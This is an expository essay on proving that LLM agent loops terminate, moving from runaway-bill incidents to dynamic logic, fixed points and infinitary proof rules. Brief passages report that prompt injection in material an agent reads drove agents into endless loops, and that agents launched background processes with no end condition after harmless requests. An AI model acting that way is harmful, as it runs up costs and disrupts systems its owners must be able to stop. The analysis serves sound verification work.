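# Verifying that agent loops terminate: finite tests and infinitary proof rules

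## Agent loops and what it means for them to stop

An agent loop is a program that repeats a step until a stop condition holds. In each step, the program observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. The pattern is older than language models. Robotics has its sense-plan-act cycle, and Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, places today's agents in the same tradition and describes them as a model that runs tools "in a while over a stop condition". In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the action by producing text, some of which requests tools such as a web search or a shell command.

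No general procedure can determine whether a loop stops for every program, but a short proof can settle the question for many particular loops. Logicians have worked out what such a proof must contain. Engineers who run agents mostly rely instead on test runs, monitoring agents as they run, and tools that scan their code. People use "it stops" to mean several different things, so we need to define it before comparing these methods.

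### Guard, body and state

Stripped down, an agent loop looks like this:

```
while the task is not done:
    take a step
```

The condition after "while" is the guard, and the line below it is the body. One execution of the body is a pass. The loop runs another pass as long as the guard is true, so the stop condition is the guard's negation. The state is everything that a pass can read or change.

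Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a typical case, the loop in the company's coding agent Claude Code. The program sends the model a prompt, runs any tools the model requests, and feeds the results back for the next response. This sequence is the loop's body, and Anthropic calls one pass through it a turn. The state is the message history plus whatever the tools can access, which may include files, databases and other people's mailboxes. A question about which files a folder holds might take two or three turns, while a request to restructure a module and update its tests can involve dozens of tool calls.

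The loop's guard tests whether the model's latest response contains a tool call, and the loop ends if it contains none, although Anthropic's overview describes the loop as repeating until the task is complete. In the documentation for Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, GitHub calls the program "purely mechanical" and says the model decides when to stop. In an ordinary while-loop, a programmer can read the guard, see which variables it depends on and work out how the body changes them. An agent loop's guard depends on the output of a neural network whose input has usually grown since the last pass.

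Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, print an example from the open-source project bisheng. A function there repeats a loop as long as finish_reason, a variable set by the model's response, is empty or equals "tool_calls". When the model requests a web search, the function appends two messages to the history and calls the model again. Nothing in the function limits the number of passes or the running time, and its "break" statement exits only an inner loop over the requested tools. If the model requests only some other tool, the code as printed appends nothing, and the next pass sends the same history again. The loop would then run forever if the model always gave the same reply to the same input.

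Macedo distinguishes the cycle just described from an outer loop that people write around it, which starts the agent, checks its result and restarts it if the check fails. In one popular version, the "Ralph loop", a short shell script repeatedly gives the agent the same prompt. Each repetition begins with an empty message history, and all lasting state is kept in files. A whole run of the inner loop is a single pass of the outer one, so proving that the inner loop stops doesn't prove that the outer loop does.

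### Two expensive loops

The most expensive recent case involved an accounting agent. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, described it in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarises that account. The agent entered a runaway loop and made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to another program's interface) in less than an hour, or more than four a second. The charges came to about $50,000, a little over three dollars per call, and the loop disrupted live business transactions. No attacker was involved. Checking a dashboard once an hour would be too slow to catch such a loop in time.

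The other, smaller case is a first-hand account. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive an ambitious project after a glitch erased his chats. The agent repeatedly went over the same data on a computer at home while he travelled in Europe with a poor connection. He had set no limit on automatic credit purchases, and the bill came to just under $500.

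Neither case shows that the loop would never have stopped, since a loop that has made 15,000 calls might still finish at call 20,000. The owners knew only that the agent had not stopped yet and that waiting was expensive, which is usually enough for the person paying. But that is a much weaker claim than "this agent does not terminate", and the difference matters when someone claims that an agent does terminate.

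### Four claims in one phrase

A run is the sequence of states that a loop goes through, one pass after another. It is finite if the guard turns false at some point, and infinite otherwise. (An agent can also hang inside a single pass, for instance on a tool call with no timeout. The claims below assume that each pass finishes.) From one and the same start a loop can have many runs, because programs usually draw a model's words at random from a distribution and because tools return different results on different days. "It terminates" can then mean any of the following:

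1. This run stops. The claim concerns one sequence of events.
2. Every run from this start stops, whatever the model produces and whatever the tools return.
3. Every run from every allowed start stops, again for every response of the environment. This is universal termination.
4. The loop stops with probability one, which is almost-sure termination. A run that goes on for ever may be possible, but all such runs together have probability zero.

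If an agent terminates universally, then every run from a given start stops, and so does any particular run from that start. Neither converse holds. An agent that has just finished may loop forever the next time it gets the same prompt, if a search returns different results. And even if an agent always finishes on one prompt, there may be another on which it never finishes.

Hou and colleagues look for failures of universal termination. They define an "infinite agentic loop" as a repeatable path through the code that has no effective bound, whether or not anyone has seen it run endlessly. They also assume an attacker who cannot change the code but can supply prompts, documents, web addresses or tickets that steer the agent into repeating itself. This is a good reason to take "for every response of the environment" literally. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email,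 the chat service Discord and a file system, cites 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues in which prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) induced endless action loops with a success rate above 80%. A developer who had tested only benign inputs would have had little warning of these loops.

Almost-sure termination means that a program stops with probability 1. The standard example is a program that flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The coin could land tails for ever, so universal termination fails, but the chance of n tails in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. Suppose an agent has a one-in-ten chance of stopping on each pass, whatever happened before. The chance that it is still running after 100 passes is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 27 in a million, and the chance that it runs for ever is zero.

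It is tempting to conclude that a loop which might stop on any pass will stop sooner or later. This is false. Let the chance of stopping be 1/4 on the first pass, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, always above zero. The chance of surviving every pass is the infinite product

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2,

so half of all runs never end. The argument from the coin works because the chance of heads stays the same, and nothing guarantees this for an agent whose message history changes with every pass. An agent that has already tried the same search forty times may be more likely to give up on the next pass, or less. There is a further difficulty with the environment. One can estimate how often a search engine times out, but an attacker who picks his inputs in order to keep the loop going does not follow a fixed distribution that a tester could have sampled beforehand.

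### Stopping with the task done

None of the four claims covers whether the agent did its job. An agent that replies "finished" to every request and calls no tools satisfies all four.

Program verification distinguishes partial from total correctness, both relative to a specification, which states what should be true when the program ends. A program is partially correct if its result is right whenever it stops, and totally correct if it is also guaranteed to stop. A program that loops forever doing nothing is therefore partially correct for every specification, because it never delivers a wrong result. People often prove partial correctness and termination separately, by different methods.

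Agent software has started to draw a similar line. GitHub's documentation distinguishes two signals, "session.idle" and "session.task_complete", and warns that their guarantees are very different. The program always emits "session.idle" when the tool-use loop ends, and the signal means only that the agent has stopped processing and is ready for the next message. According to Macedo, a well-formed loop ends in one of five states: success, no-op (there was nothing to do), blocked, stalled or exhausted, which includes running out of budget. An error or an exhausted budget never counts as success. This rules out the common mistake of recording a loop as done when it has hit its step cap (a fixed limit on the number of passes). Macedo classified a public collection of fifty loop designs by hand and found that 74% named their end states. These were catalogue designs that he did not run, so the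 figure is weak evidence of how often deployed agents keep the states apart.

Once the states are named, something still has to decide which one applies. If the only evidence is the model's final message, "success" means only that the model produced the word. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a paper on coordinating coding agents in production, treats completion as a set of claims that need evidence, and does not accept the executing agent's final answer as evidence. For a coding agent, the evidence might be a passing test suite. The test suite is a specification in the sense above, though usually an incomplete one.

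A termination claim covers only the program it names, not any processes that program leaves running. *Agents of Chaos* found that agents readily started background processes with no termination condition in response to harmless requests. In such a case, the agent loop can end properly, with the task apparently done, while a script it launched keeps running.

### A queue of support tickets

A small example makes these distinctions concrete. An agent works through a queue of customer-support tickets. Each ticket has a severity, a whole number from 1 upwards, with 1 the lowest. The guard is "the queue is not empty", and the surrounding program checks it by counting, without asking the model. On each pass the agent picks any ticket it likes and handles it. The queue is finite at the start, and nobody except the agent adds tickets while it works. (If customers could file tickets at any moment,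 no version of the agent would be certain to stop.) Three versions differ in what handling a ticket does:

- Version A: handling a ticket removes it, and that is all.
- Version B: handling a ticket removes it and may open any finite number of new tickets, each of lower severity. Tickets of severity 1 open nothing.
- Version C: handling a ticket removes it and may open any finite number of new tickets of the same severity.

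Version A stops on every run from every start. With n tickets in the queue it takes exactly n passes, whatever the model does.

Version B also stops on every run from every start, though this is less obvious. Fixing a severity-3 outage might open a severity-2 ticket for each of 4,000 affected customers, and each of those might open several severity-1 corrections to the help pages. The queue can grow enormously before it shrinks, but a ticket can only open tickets of lower severity, so the growth must eventually end. A single severity-2 ticket may lead to ten passes or ten million. No limit fixed in advance holds for all runs, so any step cap would cut off some runs that would have ended by themselves.

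Version C can run forever. Suppose that closing each ticket opens a new one at the same severity, "confirm with the customer that the ticket is closed". The queue then always holds exactly one ticket and never empties. Other runs of version C stop quickly, and it stops at once if the queue starts empty, so whether it stops depends on the run and the starting queue.

Whether version C stops with probability one depends on how many new tickets each handled ticket opens. Suppose each one opens two with probability q and none otherwise, independently of the rest. This is a standard branching process. With q = 0.4, a queue that starts with one ticket empties with probability one, after five passes on average. With q = 0.5 it still empties with probability one, but the average number of passes is infinite. With q = 0.6 the probability that it ever empties drops to two thirds. A small increase in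 how often the model opens new tickets can therefore turn an agent that stops with probability one into one that runs for ever a third of the time, with no change to the code.

All three versions are partially correct with respect to the specification "the queue is empty at the end", because the loop ends only when the guard is false, and then the queue is empty. Versions A and B are also totally correct, but version C is not. This doesn't establish the specification "every customer received a right answer", since version A could delete each ticket unread. Real agents tend to have a different guard, "the last response contained a tool call", which doesn't guarantee that the queue is empty when the loop ends. With that guard, version A might stop with half the tickets waiting, or keep calling tools long after the last ticket is gone.

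Suppose a tester who can see only the length of the queue runs version B and version C for an afternoon each. Both times the queue grows for a while, shrinks and empties. Her two logs may be identical, even though version B stops on every run and version C does not, and she could repeat the test a thousand times without telling them apart. A written proof that version B always stops would be finite too, but it would cover infinitely many runs. So which of the four claims can finite evidence support?

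## What dynamic logic says a while-loop means

Proving that a loop stops requires stating the claim exactly, and dynamic logic is a formal language for doing so. It extends modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", by giving every program its own pair of these operators, one for what must be true when the program finishes and one for what can be true. Pratt (1976) introduced it in *Semantical Considerations on Floyd-Hoare Logic* to give an older style of reasoning about programs a mathematical foundation. In *Dynamic Logic*, Harel, Kozen and Tiuryn credit a close relative, Salwicki's algorithmic logic of 1970, as the first precise system of this kind.

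Pratt's system has variables and assignments such as x := x + 1. Fischer and Ladner (1979), in *Propositional Dynamic Logic of Regular Programs*, reduced it to a propositional version, PDL. PDL builds formulas from simple statements that are true or false in a state, and programs from basic programs whose internal steps it doesn't represent. This suits agents, since nobody can write out a call to a language model as a list of assignments.

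### Programs as relations between states

In PDL, a program α stands for a relation R(α) between states. The relation contains the pair (s, t) if some run of α begins in s and finishes in t. A program started in s may be able to finish in several different states. Harel and colleagues recommend using this nondeterminism to model what the programmer can't control, such as user input or the actions of other processes. For an agent, that includes the model's replies and the results of tools. The relation records which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are, so this logic can't express almost-sure termination.

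A run that never finishes has no final state, so it contributes no pair. Much of what follows depends on this convention.

Four constructions make larger programs out of smaller ones:

- Sequence: α;β runs α and then β. Its relation contains (s, t) if there is a state u with (s, u) in R(α) and (u, t) in R(β).
- Choice: α∪β runs one of the two. Its relation contains every pair in R(α) and every pair in R(β).
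- Test: φ? changes nothing and goes on only if φ is true. Its relation contains (s, s) for each state s where φ is true, and nothing else. Where φ is false, the run is stuck.
- Repetition: α* runs α any finite number of times. Its relation contains (s, t) if, for some n ≥ 0, there are states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that begin with s and end with t, and α can lead from each to the next. Since n may be 0, every pair (s, s) belongs to it.

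The formula [α]A is true in s if A is true in every t that R(α) pairs with s, and ⟨α⟩A is true in s if A is true in at least one such t. The operator [α] is called "box" and ⟨α⟩ is called "diamond". Each can be defined from the other, because ⟨α⟩A means the same as ¬[α]¬A. The special cases that matter for termination are ⟨α⟩true, which means that at least one run of α finishes, and [α]false, which means that none does. If no run finishes, [α]A is true for every A, just as "every ticket in the queue is urgent" is true of an empty queue.

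### Taking the loop apart

PDL has no basic construct for while-loops. Fischer and Ladner define one from the four above, with φ as the guard and α as the body:

while φ do α  =  (φ?;α)*;¬φ?

The part in brackets is one pass of the loop, which tests that the guard φ is true and then executes the body. The star repeats this pass any number of times. The star alone would allow a run to stop with tickets still waiting, but the closing test ¬φ? discards every run that ends while the guard is true. No run can go on too long, because φ? blocks the next pass as soon as the guard is false. The remaining runs are those of an ordinary while-loop.

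In version A of the support agent, handling a ticket only removes it. If the queue starts with two tickets, the starred part pairs this start with itself (n = 0), with each queue of one remaining ticket (n = 1), and with the empty queue (n = 2). A third pass is impossible because the guard, "the queue is not empty", is then false. The closing test keeps only the pair that ends in the empty queue, so the loop's relation contains exactly one pair for this start, and only n = 2 produces it.

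Write γ for one guarded pass, φ?;α, and γⁿ for n of them in a row. Unfolding the definitions gives the truth conditions of both formulas:

- ⟨while φ do α⟩A is true if **for some n**, ⟨γⁿ⟩(¬φ ∧ A) is true. Some run of n guarded passes ends in a state where the guard is false and A is true.
- [while φ do α]A is true if **for every n**, [γⁿ](¬φ → A) is true. Whenever n guarded passes end in a state where the guard is false, A is true there.

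To prove the diamond formula, we need only a number of iterations, n, and one successful run of that length, and the log of such a run gives us both. The box formula is true only if a separate claim holds for each n, so the most direct rule for proving it has infinitely many premises.

Fischer and Ladner list a related law, that ⟨while φ do α⟩true is equivalent to ⟨α*⟩¬φ. The loop can stop if and only if repeatedly executing the body without checking the guard can reach a state where the guard is false. Any finishing run of the loop is such a sequence of executions. Conversely, if a sequence of executions reaches a state where φ is false, we can cut it off at the first such state. The guard was true at every earlier state, so the shortened sequence is a finishing run of the loop.

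### Why a box never guarantees a stop

Let the guard be "true", so that the loop has no way out. The closing test ¬true? is then false?, which no run can pass. A box over a sequence splits into two boxes, and [φ?]A means the same as φ → A, so:

[while true do α]false
↔ [(true?;α)*][false?]false
↔ [(true?;α)*](false → false)
↔ [(true?;α)*]true

The last line is true in every state, whatever α does, so the first line is valid. The first line means that a contradiction holds after every finishing run of this loop, which is true because the loop has no finishing runs. Any other formula could replace "false" at the end of that line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* notes that A → [while true do skip]B is provable for all A and B, where "skip" is a program that does nothing.

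Formulas of the form A → [α]B are the partial-correctness claims of Hoare's earlier calculus. Pratt describes such a claim as an upper bound on a program, because it limits which pairs may be in the relation. Removing pairs cannot make the claim false, and a program with no pairs satisfies every such claim. A partial-correctness claim can therefore show that a program never stops (let B be "false") but not that it stops.

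Pratt saw a use for boxes even with programs that are supposed to run forever, such as operating systems. He drops the closing test, so [γ*]A means that A holds after any number of passes, including the passes of runs that never end. If an agent watches a mailbox day and night and A is, for example, "no message has gone to an outside address", then [γ*]A is informative even though the agent has no final state.

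### Some run stops, or every run stops

The diamond is an adequate replacement only for deterministic programs. The formula ⟨while φ do α⟩true holds when at least one run of the loop halts, and a deterministic program has only one run from a given start. Harel and colleagues note that a nondeterministic program can have both halting and endless runs from the same start, and that it then makes no sense to call the program halting or looping on that start. The diamond formula still holds in that case, because one of the runs halts.

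The determinism has to be in the loop's body, because a loop can be determinate as a whole and still be able to run for ever. Fischer and Ladner express that a program is determinate by ⟨α⟩p → [α]p, meaning that whatever can be true afterwards must be true afterwards. If the state of each of the three ticket agents is just the list of tickets in the queue, then each version has at least one finishing run from any queue, and every finishing run ends with the queue empty. The three loops therefore have the same relation, which pairs each queue with the empty queue. Each loop is determinate, and each makes ⟨loop⟩true true in every state. Yet version C, where a ticket can open another of the same severity, can run for ever and the others can't, and no formula that refers to the loop only through its relation can distinguish them.

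What separates version C is an infinite run, and the relation leaves infinite runs out. Streett, in *Propositional Dynamic Logic of Looping and Converse*, put them back with a new operator, Δ. The formula Δα is true in s if there is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that begins with s and in which α can lead from each state to the next. PDL with this operator is called repeat-PDL. The claim that every run of the loop stops becomes

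¬Δ(φ?;α)

which means that no endless series of passes has the guard true before every one of them. If A describes the allowed starting states, then universal termination is the claim that A → ¬Δ(φ?;α) is true in every state.

This formula is right only if the body itself finishes and never blocks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a general formula, ∞(α), for "α can run for ever", with a clause for each construction. Applied to a while-loop, the clauses give

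∞(while φ do α)  ↔  Δ(φ?;α) ∨ ⟨(φ?;α)*⟩(φ ∧ ∞(α))

The second half covers the case where the loop completes some number of passes, starts another and never leaves the body. For a basic program α, ∞(α) is false by definition, so the second half disappears when the body is basic. A Ralph loop's body contains another loop, so the second half must stay. Total correctness from any state where A is true is then written as A → (¬∞(α) ∧ [α]B).

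A loop can also fail to finish because it blocks. Suppose the agent may handle only tickets assigned to it, and the only ticket left in the queue belongs to somebody else. The guard is true but the body has no possible outcome, so the loop can neither continue nor exit. There is no infinite run, so ¬Δ(φ?;α) is still true. Adding the condition [(φ?;α)*](φ → ⟨α⟩true) excludes this case by requiring that the body have a possible outcome in every state the loop can reach with its guard true.

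Endless runs can have short proofs. One of Streett's two axioms for Δ is

[α*](A → ⟨α⟩A) → (A → Δα)

If every state that α can reach where A is true allows an execution of α that keeps A true, then α can repeat for ever when started in a state where A is true. For version C, α is the guarded pass and A is "the queue holds exactly one ticket". Closing that ticket and opening one of the same severity keeps A true, so the agent can run for ever. We can know this without observing an infinite run. Streett conjectured that adding his two axioms to those of PDL suffices to prove every valid formula of the larger logic, and Sakalauskaite and Valiev proved the conjecture in 1990.

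### The same claim as a least fixed point

The modal mu-calculus, which Kozen introduced in 1983, expresses repetition by an equation in place of a star. Every formula of repeat-PDL has a translation into it that is longer by at most a constant factor. In this language "every run stops" is

μX.(¬φ ∨ [α]X)

The symbol μ denotes the smallest set X of states such that a state is in X exactly if the guard is false there or every outcome of the body is again in X. We can build X in stages, starting with the empty set X₀. X₁ contains the states where the guard is false, X₂ adds those from which every pass leads into X₁, and so on. In general, Xₙ contains the states from which no run can make n passes.

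The definition uses the smallest set because the set of all states also satisfies the condition, and it would count "while true do skip" as a loop that stops. The smallest set, X, contains exactly the states without an infinite run. If a state is outside X, its guard is true and some outcome of the body is also outside X. The same holds for that outcome and for each one after it, so the state has an infinite run. Conversely, the set of states without an infinite run satisfies the condition, so X, as the smallest such set, contains no other states.

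Replacing the box with a diamond gives μX.(¬φ ∨ ⟨α⟩X), which is equivalent to ⟨while φ do α⟩true. This single change of operator changes the meaning from "every run stops" to "some run stops". The box formula also relies on the assumption about blocking, because [α]X is true in any state where the body has no outcome. Replacing [α]X with ⟨α⟩true ∧ [α]X builds the assumption into the formula.

Emerson and Jutla showed that an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether a formula of repeat-PDL or the mu-calculus is satisfiable, which in the worst case is no harder than for PDL. The algorithm determines whether a formula could be true for some choice of basic programs and states, without examining a particular agent, so the result is consistent with the fact that no general procedure can decide termination.

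### A loop that always stops, with no limit on how long it takes

Suppose version B's queue starts with only one ticket, of severity 2. Handling it opens k tickets of severity 1, where the environment picks k from the whole numbers, and the run ends after 1 + k passes.

So ¬Δ(φ?;α) is true. But no n bounds the number of passes in every run, because the run with k = n takes n + 1 passes. The formula [γⁿ]false, which means that no run can make n passes, is therefore false for every n.

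The empty queue enters the fixed point at stage X₁, and a queue of k severity-1 tickets enters at Xₖ₊₁. The severe ticket can enter only after all of its outcomes have, and no Xₙ contains all of them. It therefore enters at the first stage after all the finite ones, so a proof that version B stops cannot simply count down in whole numbers.

The same pattern shows that Streett's operator was necessary, because no PDL formula can replace it, even one that mentions the body as well as the loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a state from which there are ever longer finite runs but no infinite one, just as with the severe ticket. Suppose that some PDL formula A were true in exactly those states that have no infinite run. Then A is true in this state. Fischer and Ladner showed how to merge the states of a model that agree on a finite list of formulas derived from A, without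 changing whether A is true. If A has size k, the merged model has at most 2ᵏ states. The original runs carry over to it, and any run with more passes than there are merged states must visit one of them twice, so it can repeat the passes in between for ever. The merged starting state therefore has an infinite run although A is still true there, which contradicts the assumption about A. Pratt's original logic, which has variables and assignments, can by contrast express the looping of while-programs. Meyer and Winklmann showed this in *On the Expressive Power of Dynamic Logic*, disproving a conjecture by Harel and Pratt.

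### When a bound must exist

Version B lacks a bound only because one pass can have infinitely many outcomes. If every pass has finitely many outcomes and all runs from a given start stop, then there is a longest run from that start. This follows from König's lemma, a theorem about infinite trees.

A state is unbounded if, for every n, some run from it makes at least n passes. Suppose each pass has finitely many possible outcomes and the starting state is unbounded. Then at least one outcome of the first pass is also unbounded, because otherwise each outcome would have a limit on its runs, and the largest of these limits plus 1 would limit the runs from the start. The same argument applies to that unbounded outcome, and repeating it forever gives an infinite run. So if there is no infinite run, there is a limit on the number of passes from the start.

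In version B the argument fails where it takes the largest limit. The outcomes of handling the severe ticket have the limits 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there is no largest. Suppose instead that the ticket system refuses to open more than m new tickets per pass. One ticket of severity s then leads to at most

1 + m + m² + … + mˢ⁻¹

passes. With m = 4,000 and a severity-3 ticket, that is 16,004,001. The bound is correct, but few owners would want to use it as a step cap.

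Real agents usually meet the condition. A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary, so if the program limits the length of its replies, there are finitely many possible replies. If the program also limits the length of tool results, each pass has finitely many outcomes. So if such an agent stops on every run from a given prompt and set of files, there is an upper bound on the number of passes those runs can take. But the argument assumes that every run stops, so it cannot help to prove it. It also gives no practical way to find the bound. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model works with) and replies of up to 1,000 tokens, a single pass has more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible replies to check. The bound also applies to only one starting state. Version A needs n passes for n tickets, so even this simplest agent has no bound that covers every queue.

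## The rule with infinitely many premises, and its finite replacements

The most direct way to prove a box formula about a loop is to prove a separate claim for each number of passes, then infer the formula from all of them at once. Logicians call the rule that permits this inference infinitary because it has infinitely many premises. Nobody can write them all out, but a system with this rule can derive everything that follows from an infinite set of assumptions about a loop, which no system of finite rules can do. A single formula that is valid, meaning true in every state of every model, always has a finite proof as well, and logicians have found several ways to construct one.

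### One premise for each number of passes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the rule in a form that the logician Robert Goldblatt used in 1992:

from [β][αⁿ]A for every n ≥ 0, infer [β][α*]A

Here αⁿ is α executed n times in a row, and α⁰ does nothing. The rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If [β][α*]A were false in some state, then for some n, a run of β followed by n executions of α would end in a state where A is false, so the premise for that n would be false too.

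The program β allows the rule to include assumptions. Since [B?]C means the same as B → C, replacing β with B? gives the rule "from B → [αⁿ]A for every n, infer B → [α*]A". For a while-loop with guard φ and body α, where γ is again the guarded pass φ?;α, the premises are B → [γⁿ](¬φ → A), one for each n, and the conclusion is B → [while φ do α]A.

Suppose the program around the support agent's model writes a log entry whenever it removes a ticket from the queue. Let J be "every removed ticket has a log entry". If J is true before a pass, it is true afterwards, whatever the model does, so J → [γ]J holds in every state. The proof for two passes uses this fact twice, and the proof for n + 1 passes adds one step to the proof for n passes. The infinitary rule combines all these proofs into a proof of J → [γ*]J.

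An ordinary proof is a finite tree with the conclusion at its root and axioms or assumptions at its leaves. The proof just described is an infinite tree whose root has one branch for each n. The branch for n is about n steps long, so every branch ends but there is no longest one. The runs of version B from a single severity-2 ticket form a tree of the same shape, since they can be any length and all of them stop.

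A step in an infinitary proof may have infinitely many premises, but no branch of the proof may be infinite. On an infinite branch, each statement would depend on the next, and none would rest on an axiom. *Strong Completeness and Limited Canonicity for PDL* (Renardel de Lavalette, Kooi and Verbrugge, 2008) ensures this by defining derivability as the smallest relation closed under its rules. This definition also allows proofs by induction on derivations. If the axioms have some property, and every rule preserves it from premises to conclusion, then everything derivable has it.

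The tree for J can be described by a short instruction for turning the proof for n passes into the proof for n + 1. A reader can check the whole tree by showing that this instruction works for every n, using ordinary induction outside the logic. Most infinite proof trees have no finite description. Even if each premise had only two proofs, choosing one for every n would give uncountably many trees, while there are only countably many finite texts.

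### Passes and starting states

Each premise is a claim about many situations, often infinitely many. The formula [αⁿ]A is valid only if A holds after n passes from every starting state and for every response of the environment along the way. The number of passes and the number of starting states are separate infinities that are easy to confuse.

The infinitary rule has a premise for each n, and each premise must hold from every starting state. A test run of 40 passes checks the premises for n = 0 to n = 40 from a single starting state and provides no evidence about n = 41. If the model's replies or the tools' results can vary, the run doesn't settle all 41 premises even for that state, because [α⁴⁰]A covers every possible sequence of forty outcomes and the run contains one. A successful run therefore never establishes a premise that has to hold for more than one starting state, but a failed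 run can refute one. If A is false after 12 passes, the premise for n = 12 is false, and so is the conclusion.

A step cap of 100 passes leaves only 101 rows, from n = 0 to n = 100, but still infinitely many columns. An agent with finitely many possible states has finitely many columns but still has a row for every n. In that second case, checking a finite number of rows is enough, for a reason explained below. Testers call that number a completeness threshold.

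### What no finite set of rules can derive

Consider the following infinite set of formulas:

⟨α*⟩¬p,  p,  [α]p,  [α²]p,  [α³]p,  …

No state can make all of them true. The first formula means that some number of passes can lead to a state where p is false, and each of the others rules out one number. Yet every finite subset is consistent. If the largest n in the subset is 40, for example, the first state in a chain of 42 makes every formula in the subset true, provided that α leads from each state to the next and p is true everywhere except in the last. From the first state, p holds after 0 to 40 passes and fails after 41.

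A logic is compact if every set of formulas without a model has a finite subset without a model. Propositional and predicate logic are compact, but PDL is not, which *Many-valued coalgebraic dynamic logics* (2025) lists as well known.

The formulas [αⁿ]p for all n together entail [α*]p, but no sound system with only finite rules can prove [α*]p from them. A proof in such a system is finite, so it uses only finitely many of these formulas, and for any finite number of them there is a chain that makes them true and [α*]p false.

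A proof system is weakly complete if it can derive every valid formula, and strongly complete if it can derive every consequence of every set of premises, including infinite sets. The two agree for finite sets, because one can join the premises with "and" and check whether the resulting implication is valid. PDL has weakly complete finite systems, but Renardel de Lavalette and colleagues point out that a strongly complete one has to be infinitary.

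Similarly, suppose an immortal tester runs a deterministic agent and reports after each pass whether p still holds. If every report is positive, the reports together entail that p holds after any number of passes, but she will never have filed enough to entail this. By contrast, anyone who knows that the surrounding program always writes the log entry has a reason that applies to every pass, and can stop after checking one.

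### Why the infinitary system is strongly complete

Renardel de Lavalette and colleagues start from the usual axioms of PDL, replace induction with the infinitary rule, and show that the resulting system is strongly complete. This requires showing that whenever A has no derivation from a set of premises, some model has a state where all the premises are true and A is false.

The method builds states out of formulas. It starts with the premises and ¬A, which are consistent together because A is not derivable from the premises. It then goes through a list of all formulas in the language and adds each formula or its negation, keeping the set consistent at every stage. The union of all stages contains, for each formula, either the formula or its negation.

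In a compact logic the union is consistent, because a contradiction would need only finitely many formulas and so would have appeared at some finite stage. This argument fails with an infinitary rule. The construction might add ¬[α*]p at one stage and then [αⁿ]p for each n in turn at later stages, which would make the union inconsistent even though every stage is consistent.

The remedy is to add a witness whenever the construction adds the negation of a formula [α;β*]B. The witness is ¬[α;βᵏ]B for the smallest k such that [α;βᵏ]B is not yet derivable. Such a k exists, because otherwise the infinitary rule would make [α;β*]B derivable. The witness fixes a number of passes through β after which B can fail, so later stages cannot rule out every such number.

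The remaining step is to show that the union, call it U, is consistent. Renardel de Lavalette and colleagues prove by induction over derivations that, for every program α, if B is derivable from a set D and U contains [α]C for every C in D, then U contains [α]B. This proof needs the program in front of the star in the infinitary rule. When a derivation ends with that rule, the induction puts α in front of all its premises, and U is closed under the rule in this form. If α is the test "true?", the result implies that U contains everything derivable from U. Since U doesn't contain "false", it is consistent.

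The model's states are all the maximal consistent sets. A basic program a leads from U to V if V contains every formula C for which U contains [a]C. It remains to show that a formula is true in a state if and only if the state contains it. The proof is by induction, with [βⁿ]B counted as simpler than [β*]B even though [βⁿ]B may be much longer to write. The formula [β*]B is true in U if and only if [βⁿ]B is true in U for every n. By the induction hypothesis, this holds if and only if U contains [βⁿ]B for every n, which by the unfolding axiom and the infinitary rule holds if and only if U contains [β*]B.

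Renardel de Lavalette and colleagues believe that completeness proofs from 1988 and 1991 for a comparable system are incorrect because they rely on a lemma for compact logics, and report that one of the proofs' authors agreed in private. They also found that their own model unexpectedly has two states U and V such that V contains C whenever U contains [a*]C, yet no finite number of executions of a leads from U to V. For each n, there is a formula that excludes a path of n steps, but no single formula of the form [a*]C excludes paths of every length.

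### Replacing the premises by induction

Segerberg proposed a finite system for PDL in 1977. Besides all propositional tautologies it has these axioms:

- Distribution: [α](A → B) → ([α]A → [α]B)
- Sequence: [α;β]A ↔ [α][β]A
- Choice: [α∪β]A ↔ [α]A ∧ [β]A
- Test: [A?]B ↔ (A → B)
- Unfolding: [α*]A ↔ A ∧ [α][α*]A
- Induction: A ∧ [α*](A → [α]A) → [α*]A

It has two rules, modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B) and necessitation (from A, infer [α]A). One can replace the induction axiom by the induction rule:

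from A → [α]A, infer A → [α*]A

The induction rule follows from the infinitary one. Given A → [α]A, necessitation and distribution give [α]A → [α][α]A, hence A → [α²]A, and so on for every n. The infinitary rule then gives A → [α*]A. The induction rule covers exactly the cases where one fact about a single pass proves all the premises, and it infers the conclusion directly from that fact.

The rule is as strong as the axiom, although the axiom requires α to preserve A only in the states that α* can reach. To derive the axiom, we apply the rule to a longer formula. Let B be A ∧ [α*](A → [α]A). By unfolding, B implies that both A and the second half of B hold after the next pass, so B → [α]B is provable. The rule then gives B → [α*]B, and since B implies A, the induction axiom follows.

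Unfolding alone doesn't determine what the star means. *Propositional Dynamic Logic has Craig Interpolation* (Borzechowski, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) describes [α*]A as the largest solution of the equation x ↔ A ∧ [α]x, which can have other solutions. If α is the program that does nothing, for example, the equation becomes x ↔ A ∧ x, and "false" solves it. Induction adds the condition that [α*]A is the largest solution, so every other solution implies it.

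This makes boxes much easier to prove than termination. To show that a state belongs to the largest solution, we only need to find any solution that contains it. Termination corresponds to the smallest solution, as the last section showed, so finding a solution that contains a state doesn't prove that the loop terminates from that state.

### An invariant for the support agent

A formula that every pass preserves is a loop invariant, and J, "every removed ticket has a log entry", is one. Let φ be "the queue is not empty" and α the body. The proof that J survives the whole loop takes seven lines:

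1. J ∧ φ → [α]J, from reading the code
2. J → [φ?][α]J, by the test axiom
3. J → [φ?;α]J, by the sequence axiom
4. J → [(φ?;α)*]J, by the induction rule
5. J → [(φ?;α)*](¬φ → J ∧ ¬φ), by propositional logic inside the box
6. J → [(φ?;α)*][¬φ?](J ∧ ¬φ), by the test axiom
7. J → [while φ do α](J ∧ ¬φ), by the sequence axiom and the definition of the loop

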